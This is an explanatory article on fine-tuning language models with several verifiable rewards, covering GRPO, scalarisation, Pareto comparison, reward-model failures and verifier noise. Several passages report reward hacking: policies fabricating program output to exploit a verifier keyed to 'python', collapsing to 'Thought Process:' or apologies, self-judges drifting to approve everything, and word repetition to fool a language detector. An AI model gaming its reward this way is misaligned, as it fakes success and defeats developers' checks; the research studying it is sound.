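# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models without a reliable reward model

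## What does training a language model on several rewards involve?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from several scores at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single score, the reward, and the system learns to do whatever earns more of it. Many practical problems do not fit into one score. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a power station. Its operators want electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods, and improving one often worsens another.

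After a language model has learned to predict text in general, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further for particular uses. Reinforcement learning is a common way to do this. The reward often comes from a reward model, a neural network that has learned from human or AI judgements to score answers. Where no reliable reward model exists, as in languages and domains with little data, developers can use verifiers. A verifier is a program that checks one requirement of an answer, and the reward it computes is called a verifiable reward.

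Suppose a small language model answers a maths problem, and three verifiers check its response. One compares the final answer with the known solution. Another checks for the required tags, which separate the reasoning from the answer. The third counts tokens (words and word fragments) and passes any response of up to 4,000. These checks come from real systems. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a large model on correctness and tags. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models on correctness and the 4,000-token limit.

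### Policy, rollout, reward and advantage

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running it draws one token and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. An answer sampled from the policy during training is a rollout.

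The goal of training, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write it, is to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, τ for a rollout and R for its reward. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the training program samples a few and adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely.

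A rollout's advantage is how much better it scored than the other rollouts for the same prompt. The comparison matters because a correct answer carries little information if the model always solves that problem, and a lot if it succeeds once in fifty attempts. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a larger update when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

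The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates advantages with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which saves a lot of memory by removing that network. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. GRPO and its variants are now widely used for training on verifiable rewards.

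### One GRPO update, step by step

The program first samples a group of rollouts for one prompt. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 per question, as did Liu and colleagues, while Shao and colleagues sampled 64. This example uses four, which is few enough to calculate by hand. Suppose for now that only the correctness verifier is running and that two of the four answers are right, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

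The program then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the mean reward of the G rollouts in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. In this example μ and σ are both 0.5, so the two correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. If only one of the four were right, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would get −0.58 each, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. According to Shen and colleagues, implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group, and either way that prompt contributes no reward signal to the update.

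(Conventions differ slightly on the standard deviation. The figures above divide the squared deviations by G. Liu and colleagues give advantages of ±0.7071 for a pair of rollouts with rewards 0 and 1, which corresponds to dividing by G − 1; the convention above would give ±1.)

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a muddled passage in the middle of a correct answer along with the rest of it.

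What remains is to change the parameters. GRPO does this by increasing the following quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\frac{S_{i,t}}{G\,n_i}\right]$$

in which each token contributes

$$S_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

The two sums run over the rollouts in the group and the tokens in each rollout. Since nᵢ is the length of rollout i, the program averages S first within each rollout and then across the group. The ratio ρ is the probability the policy now gives a token divided by the probability it gave when the rollout was sampled. This ratio is 1 at the start of an update.

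Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was sampled. If its rollout has a positive advantage, training raises that probability, but the token's gradient (the direction of change that training follows) becomes zero above 0.12. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the probability, and the gradient becomes zero below 0.08. Clipping never blocks a correction, because a token whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient.

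The limit matters only when a program takes several steps on the same set of rollouts. Shao and colleagues took one step per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1. DeepSeek-AI split each set of 8,192 rollouts into 16 portions and updated on them in turn, so by the later portions the policy had changed since generating the rollouts. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the company set a very loose limit, ε = 10. It found that a low value could cut off the gradient for many tokens and that a high one could make training unstable.

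The last term, βD, is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the policy with a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

Both probabilities refer to the same token at the same position. D is zero when they are equal and grows as they diverge. The penalty's strength depends on β, which Shao and colleagues set to 0.04 and DeepSeek-AI set to 0.001. If the policy has doubled a token's probability relative to the reference, the penalty pushes the token's log-probability down with a gradient of 0.02 at the larger setting and 0.0005 at the smaller, while an advantage of +1 pushes it up with a gradient of 1. DeepSeek-AI weakened the constraint further by replacing the reference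 with the latest policy every 400 steps.

After the update, the program samples new rollouts from the changed policy and repeats the cycle. Liu and colleagues ran it for 500 steps in their maths experiments, and DeepSeek-AI ran it for 10,400 steps to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Few current systems use the formula unchanged. The widely used training library documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets β to zero by default because several studies found the KL term inessential. It also drops the division by each rollout's own length. With equal advantages, that division penalizes each token of a wrong 8,000-token answer half as much as each token of a wrong 4,000-token answer, a side effect that matters when length is itself an objective. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives two further examples, the open language models OLMo 3 and Magistral, whose developers left out the KL term and the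 group standard deviation as well.

### From one reward to several

Together, the three verifiers give each rollout a reward vector, with one entry each for correctness, tags and length. GRPO needs a single number per rollout. Turning the vector into one number is called scalarisation, and the usual shortcut is to add up the entries. Liu and colleagues describe this as the general practice in work with several rewards, and DeepSeek-AI added its accuracy and format rewards with equal weight.

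The same four rollouts now look like this:

| Rollout | Correct | Tags | Within 4,000 tokens | Sum | Advantage from correctness alone | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |

The mean of the sums is 2 and their standard deviation is 0.71. Rollout 2 solved the problem but was too long, while rollout 3 was short and tidy but wrong. Adding up their rewards gives both the same sum, equal to the mean, so training neither encourages the correct answer nor discourages the wrong one.

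Weights can restore a difference. If correctness counts double, the sums become 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the advantages +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Hugging Face's library lets its users set such a weight for each reward function. Someone still has to choose the numbers, usually before knowing what they will do to the trained model. Hayes and colleagues call the common routine of adjusting a summed reward, training, looking at the result and adjusting again "a semi-blind manual process". It may end at an acceptable model, but the engineer has seen only the few weightings that were tried, and a much better one may lie elsewhere. (Some trade-offs are also beyond the reach of any weighted sum.)

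### Comparing models on more than one objective

Each answer gets its own reward vector, and averaging these vectors over many answers scores the model on each objective. Because each verifier here returns either 0 or 1, each average is the share of answers that pass that check. A trained model can therefore be plotted as a point on a chart with one axis per objective.

Three models from Liu and colleagues illustrate this. All started from DeepSeek-R1-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and their scores are for the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

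| Model | Training | Accuracy | Answers within 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GRPO on the sum of the two rewards | 50.2% | 97.9% |
| B | GDPO, which normalises each reward separately | 53.1% | 99.8% |
| C | GDPO, with the length reward paid only for correct answers | 57.7% | 87.7% |

Model B beats A on both counts, so B Pareto-dominates A, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, anyone who prefers more of each objective to less will prefer B to A, whatever relative importance they give the objectives, so A can be discarded without asking about their preferences.

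Neither B nor C dominates the other, because C is more accurate and B keeps to the limit more often. Together they form the Pareto front of this small collection, which is the set of options that no other available option dominates. Adding a fourth model could remove either of them from the front. The untrained starting model would not remove either one, as it scored 55.4% with only 14.4% of its answers within the limit. C dominates the starting model, but B does not, because B's answers became shorter at the same time as its accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

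Comparing models by dominance does not account for error in the measured scores, which calls for some caution with a test this small. The 2024 AIME has thirty problems, so reliably solving one more adds 3.3 points, more than the 2.9-point difference in accuracy between A and B.

Researchers often compare sets of models by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the chart that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. If the reference point is zero on both axes, as in *MOCHA* (2026), model B covers a rectangle of 53.1 × 99.8 = 5,299. Model C reaches further along the accuracy axis and adds a strip 4.6 wide and 87.7 high, or 403. The total is 5,703 out of a possible 10,000. Model A adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's.

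Hypervolume is popular partly because it does not require knowing the best front that any training could achieve, as *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. However, it is sensitive to the reference point, which *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as a carefully chosen lower bound on each objective, so a hypervolume reported without that point is hard to interpret. Moving the point from zero to 50% on both axes shrinks the total area to 328, of which C's strip supplies 173, and raises the strip's share from 7% to 53%. Measured from zero, B alone covers more area than C alone, but measured from 50% it covers about half as much.

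### Three different aims

People who train on several rewards may be after quite different things, and a method that serves one aim can be useless for another.

A developer may need answers that are correct, properly tagged and short enough all at once. The relevant measure is then joint success, the share of answers that meet every requirement. Separate averages for each requirement give only a range for this share. Leaving tags aside, B's joint success is between 52.9% and 53.1%, because almost all of its answers are short enough. C's could be anywhere from 45.4% to 57.7%, depending on how many of its overlong answers are correct. The published averages therefore cannot show which model is better for this purpose.

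**One model with a chosen trade-off.** Here the developer accepts that some requirements will not be fully met and knows how much each is worth. With a weighted sum, C is the better choice only if a point of accuracy is worth more than about 2.6 points of compliance with the limit. The preference can also be a threshold. Roijers and colleagues treat a policy that violates a constraint as inferior to every policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. If at least 95% of answers must be short enough, C fails and B is the better choice. If 85% is enough, C is better because it is more accurate. A single model is enough whether the developer uses a weighted sum or a threshold, just as a traveller with a fixed budget needs only one itinerary, an example from *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024).

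Sometimes nobody can say in advance how much each reward should count, so training needs to produce a set of models with different trade-offs to choose from. Roijers and colleagues describe two such situations. In one, the weights become known only later, as in a transport system whose pollution costs follow a fluctuating market price. In the other, the people deciding may never be able to put numbers on what they want, perhaps because they are a committee and disagree. Roijers and colleagues also argue that choosing among real alternatives is easier than weighing hypothetical ones.

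Hypervolume suits this last aim but can mislead when applied to the others. Suppose one model is always correct but keeps to the limit 40% of the time, and a second always keeps to the limit but is correct 40% of the time. Measured from zero, the pair has a hypervolume of 6,400, while a single model that scores 75% on both has only 5,625. Yet each model in the pair passes both checks exactly 40% of the time, and the single model does so at least 50% of the time. A developer who can deploy only one model and needs answers that pass both checks should therefore choose the single model, despite its smaller hypervolume.

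## Why might there be no reliable reward model, and what can replace it?

A reward model starts from comparisons. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a neural network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y^{+}\text{ preferred to }y^{-})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-}))}}$$

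Here r is the score, x the prompt, y⁺ the answer that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for y⁺ gives 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt has no effect. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. When comparing answers, annotators can also reasonably disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

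### How reward models fail

The simplest problem is a shortage of judgements. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found that a reward model trained on 8,192 comparisons, in which the preferred answer was the better of two, was no more accurate than one trained on 2,048 comparisons in which it was the best of sixteen. A small dataset can therefore be more useful if the answers in each pair differ clearly, but even the smaller dataset here had thousands of pairs. The labels came from another reward model, which is cheaper and probably more consistent than a group of people. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to learn more from each judgement by using the annotator's response time as a sign of how strong the preference was. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% of the usual data, a useful reduction, but it would not help with a language that has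 no preference data at all.

Developers who have no reward model for a language usually borrow one trained on other languages. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two open reward models on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India, using translations of three English preference datasets. The models' accuracy at picking the better of two answers ranged from 44% to 63% and averaged about 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing. For a request to explain how to hot-wire a car, one model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in Bodo, although it ranked the same pair correctly in English and Hindi. Adding well-chosen examples from related languages to the reward model's input raised accuracy to between 58% and 78%, but many rankings were still wrong.

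Newer reward models do better on larger languages. *CroCo* (2026) found that two recent ones beat the older baselines on M-RewardBench, a test of the same kind translated into 23 languages. But a model that ranks answers well can still score them inconsistently across languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave evaluators the same content in 23 languages and found that they gave it higher scores in languages with less training data. With one cut-off for all languages, the share of answers accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though the evaluators often ranked pairs correctly more than 90% of the time. One reward model scored a poor answer about free speech −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

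For GRPO, the damage depends on whether all the rollouts in a group are in the same language. If they are, subtracting the group's mean reward removes the shift. If some switch language, the shift becomes part of their advantage, and the policy can get a higher reward by switching.

Subject matter affects accuracy too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, cites a weak model judge that wrongly credited answers at a rate of 10.3% on medical marking criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones.

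Over-optimisation can make even an initially accurate reward model unreliable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true reward. In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies against a second model that imitated it. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their gold scores rose and then fell.

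The cause is often easy to see afterwards. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured the same pattern with a reward based on lists of marking criteria. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%. The decline can also start almost immediately. In a legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward* (2026), true accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 as the reward rose.

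DeepSeek-AI said it scored DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tasks with rules because neural reward models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would take more computing power and complicate the process. Retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

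### What can stand in for a reward model

**Format parsers and length counters** need the least human input. A developer writes the rule once and it applies to every prompt, with no answer key or annotators. However, such a rule cannot judge content. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for two science-fiction books and a response ending with a set phrase. A program can count two items and find the phrase, but it cannot tell whether the books are science fiction. Training on a few such rules also may not carry over to others. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models tend to overfit to a small set of checkable constraints.

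An exact-answer check needs one trusted final answer per problem, so it suits arithmetic and multiple-choice questions better than advice or translation. It does not test whether the reasoning was sound, and it can reject a right answer in an unfamiliar form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and the most common causes were differences in language, formatting or notation. A checker built for English may therefore be unreliable in a language with other conventions for writing numbers. Results also depend on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent answers.

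For code, the developer needs unit tests for each problem and a safe place to run the program. A program can pass the tests and still fail on inputs they leave out. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, eightyfold, measured success fell by up to 19–29%. Model-written tests, an option where data are scarce, can themselves be wrong. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 61.9% of model-written tests for repairing software were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

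Some tasks have no short answer to check and no code to run. If someone has written a good reference answer for each prompt, a program can reward similarity to it. Reference answers take much more writing than an answer key, and the score cannot distinguish a bad answer from a good one that is worded differently from the reference. An answer can also share many words with the reference and still be wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a search agent trained on F1, which in question answering usually measures the words shared with the reference. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

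One variant uses the probability that the policy itself assigns to the reference answer as the reward. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reward ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based check. The probability-based reward still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

### A model that judges itself

The remaining option is to let the policy score its own answers. Work by Dash and colleagues at Cohere suggests that this requires a good deal, even though it needs no reference.

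Their method breaks each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. If a prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist asks about the number of bullets, the subject and the forbidden word. A language model answers each question, and in the basic version the reward is the fraction answered yes, so a response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3. The team trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 56,339 English prompts whose requirements a program could also check. They used that program to measure the results but not to compute the training reward.

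When the policy judged its own answers without safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Because the same parameters produced both the answers and the verdicts, an update could raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the verdicts more lenient, and the judge drifted towards approving every answer.

Dash and colleagues then added several safeguards. The model voted up to eight times on each checklist question. It also trained as a judge, partly on examples with known correct verdicts and partly on its own recent answers where the votes were lopsided. A penalty discouraged yes votes on answers that had failed the checklist overall. The score now rose to 77.0% after 100 steps.

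Separate judges did far better. The open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B brought the policy to 84.2% and 85.0%, and the exact program brought it to 88.9% when used as the reward. These runs lasted 500 steps, so they can't be compared fairly with self-judging. A run that used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge is more informative. Its score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost unchanged from the start. Freezing the judge prevented the collapse, but this judge was too weak to improve the policy.

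So self-judging depends on labelled verdicts, on a model that can already tell good answers from bad in the language concerned, and on the checklists, which came from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. When the starting policy wrote the checklists instead, the result with the 20-billion-parameter judge dropped from 82.4% to 75.1%. Such a system cannot check requirements missing from the checklist, or catch mistakes that the model makes both as writer and as judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises checking a model judge against people in each language, at least on a small sample.

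Majority voting avoids labelled verdicts by treating the most common answer in a group as correct. It can work for a while even when most majority answers are wrong. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct because a wrong answer rarely matched a wrong majority. In longer training on large datasets, such self-generated rewards eventually collapsed.

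### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

A false acceptance is a reward for a wrong answer. A false rejection is the refusal of a reward to a right one. Let a be the share of right answers that a verifier accepts, b the share of wrong answers it accepts, and p the policy's true accuracy. Right answers contribute ap to the average reward and wrong ones b(1 − p), so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]=ap+b(1-p)=b+(a-b)\,p$$

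If a verifier accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, the average reward is b + (a − b) × accuracy. A perfect verifier has a = 1 and b = 0, so the average reward equals accuracy. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a ten-point gain in accuracy raises the average reward by only six points. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant b, so the gap a − b is what matters.

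| Verifier | Task | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Maths | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Language model | Maths | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, whole answer at once | Instructions | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one checklist item | Instructions | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, whole answer at once | Instructions | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one checklist item | Instructions | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

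The maths figures come from Gupta and Joshi, and the others from Dash and colleagues. The gap matters especially when a developer adds several rewards together. If the correctness check has a gap of 0.5 and a length counter makes no mistakes, then with equal weights a right answer earns half a point on average and a short answer earns a full point. The noisy check has halved the effective weight of correctness.

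Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not restore the lost signal, because random mistakes add variation of their own. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

$$\frac{a-b}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, mistakes included. If half of the answers are right, the difference is 2 with a perfect verifier, 1.8 with the rule-based maths checker and about 1.0 with the language model.

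In their simplified model of training, a positive gap always leads to full accuracy eventually, but more slowly. When the gap is zero, the policy drifts without learning, and when it is negative, the policy gets worse. In their experiments on Python programming, the turning point was also at zero. Real training stops long before full accuracy, and the type of mistake affects the score at that point. With the gap fixed at 0.3, final scores were 16.0 when false rejections dominated and 14.6 when false acceptances did, compared with 20.8 without noise.

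How much the gap means also depends on the standard it is measured against. GPT-OSS-120B has a much smaller gap when judging whole answers than when judging single items, yet training with either method produced about equally good policies (85.6% and 85.0% on IFEval). Dash and colleagues suggest that the judge sometimes rejected answers for faults in content that the reference program could not detect, so those rejections were counted as errors.

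### Noise the policy can and cannot exploit

Several experiments have found that training can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and sometimes inverted all the test results in a group. Inverting 20% of the groups lowered the final reward by less than one point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty range at 20% included a loss of nearly three points. This is partly because inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so with 30% of groups inverted, the average update keeps its direction and 40% of its strength.

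Mistakes on individual rollouts lowered the reward more than mistakes that inverted whole groups. With 10% of rollouts affected, the best reward was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when 10% of groups were inverted and 0.900 with no noise, though some of these figures come from only two runs. Replacing the tests with a model judge gave 0.871 for a judge with 30 billion parameters and 0.704 for one with 4 billion, both above the untrained policy's 0.487.

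*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random inversions are a poor model of a rule-based checker, which makes the same mistake every time. Its experiments used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own errors. Scores across five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Despite their contradictory titles, the two papers have compatible results because they studied different kinds of error.

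The outcome can be far worse when the policy can cause the verifier's errors. The formula above treats a and b as constants, but both are averages over the answers the policy currently writes. For example, a verifier might have only one flaw, which is that it accepts any answer containing a certain word. If 5% of wrong answers contain the word when training begins, b is 0.05 and the verifier looks excellent. Once every answer contains it, a and b are both 1, and the reward no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

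Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this experiment on sums with decimals. Training with a clean verifier brought accuracy to 85.6%. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%. The results differed because answers that opened with "Certainly" still solved the sum in the normal way, while those with "python" included fake program output and an invented result.

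To predict which words are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average true advantage of the answers that already contained them. Common words tended to cause a plateau if their average was positive and a collapse if it was negative. Rare words with a negative average usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them. The verifier's overall error rate predicted the harm poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer mistakes at the start.

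False rejections were much less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and learned the task late. Another model, OLMo, kept writing English and repeated words until the language detector misclassified the text. A developer who rewards answers for being in a low-resource language relies on the same kind of detector.

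Model judges have such weak spots even when nobody plants them. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Occasional reliable checks can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept using the word. Spot checks only before training would have missed the problem because the policy had not yet developed the habit. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

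## How are correctness, format and length turned into rewards?

A verifier records facts about an answer, such as which tests a program passed or how many tokens a response used. A developer then chooses a formula to convert those facts into a reward, and two sensible formulas can rank the same answers differently.

### Correctness when there are several checks

A maths problem with one right answer usually gets a binary reward, which is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Code is less simple because a program normally faces many unit tests. Let K be the number of tests, and let sₖ be 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails. Two common rewards are

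$$R_{\text{all}}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}s_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{rate}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

The all-pass reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests it passes, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0 under all-pass and 0.9 under pass-rate. Averaged over many programs, the all-pass reward equals the joint success rate, which is the share of programs that pass every test, while the pass-rate reward equals the mean of the individual tests' pass rates.

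The all-pass reward often gives no signal, even though it fits the goal better, since few people want a program that nearly works. If 1% of the policy's programs pass every test, a group of 16 contains none of them 85% of the time. Every rollout in such a group earns zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. The pass-rate reward can still give those rollouts different scores.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether the extra signal helps. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. Most runs used GRPO, but one pair used RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single program passes every test,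 and pass@16, the chance that at least one of sixteen does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-pass reward | Pass@1, pass-rate reward | Pass@16, all-pass reward | Pass@16, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

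The pass-rate reward never gained more than 0.3 points on pass@1, and it lost about two points on pass@16 every time. With DeepSeek-R1-7B and GRPO, it sped up early learning, but the all-pass run caught up. Starting with the pass-rate reward and switching to all-pass after 256 steps gave the same final performance as using all-pass throughout. Giving harder tests more weight did slightly worse.

Li and colleagues traced the problem to the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems for which the group contained no fully correct program, applied one update, and found that a known correct solution had hardly become more probable. In one example, the task was to find, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the cells together and then divided, which passed 84% of the tests before the numbers grew so large that it ran out of time.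 Another took a more promising approach but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the pass-rate reward favoured the first program even though its approach was a dead end.

This was common. In 57% of the 392 problems, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one nearly correct program had a negative one, so their effects partly cancelled. (DeepSeek-R1 decided which programs were nearly correct, so the percentage is approximate.)

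The finding may not carry over to rewards for separate requirements, such as correctness and format. Unit tests all check one property, correctness, and a program that passes most of them may be no closer to being correct. An answer with the right result but the wrong tags only needs its tags fixed, so partial credit is less likely to be misleading.

### Why the size of a format bonus matters

*PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to turn written descriptions of planning problems into code for an optimisation solver. The model could run code and revise it over up to eight turns. A rollout earned 1.0 if its final code ran and produced the known best value, such as the lowest possible cost, to within 0.001. It also earned 0.2 if a parser could extract code from the final answer, and 0.1 if the rollout contained the opening and closing tags for interpreter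 output. Each rollout could earn the 0.1 only once, so the policy could not collect more by running code repeatedly.

To see what the size of a bonus does, let p be the share of correct rollouts in a group, f the share with the required format and b the bonus, with correctness worth 1. The mean reward is p + bf. A wrong answer in the right format earns b, so training reinforces it whenever b exceeds that mean, which happens when

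$$b>\frac{p}{1-f}$$

If a group of eight answers, the size Lu and colleagues used, has one correct answer and four in the right format, including the correct one, then a format bonus above 0.25 gives well-formatted wrong answers a positive advantage. With a bonus of 0.2, the three well-formatted wrong answers get an advantage of −0.06, which is nearly neutral, and the correct answer gets +2.40. With a bonus of 1, the wrong answers in the right format get +0.50 and the correct one falls to +1.85. (The standard deviation used here divides by G − 1, as in PEARL.) The rarer correct answers are, the smaller the bonus has to be to avoid rewarding well-formatted wrong answers.

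Keeping the format bonus small does not limit its effect in a group with no correct answers. Format is then the only difference in reward between rollouts, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a bonus of 0.2 the same advantages as a bonus of 1. This can help early in training, when the policy has to learn the format before a verifier can parse its answers, but the policy may also learn nothing beyond the format. In *COPO* (2025), a 0.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model earned 0 for a bad format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer. Its formatting became stable within 40 steps, but it never found correct answers. Most groups then had equal rewards, and training stalled.

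Leaving out the format reward also causes problems, particularly for models that call tools. Without it, the agents in *Agent World Model* (2026) were still making format errors more than 20% of the time after 50 steps, and they completed fewer than 40% of their tasks. With the reward, errors quickly fell to a low level and rollouts took about 27% less time.

A policy can also stop following a format it had learned. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes maths training in which a frozen reward model scored each step of a solution. The policy almost stopped putting its final answers in the required box, and measured accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding a reward for correct final answers did not prevent this.

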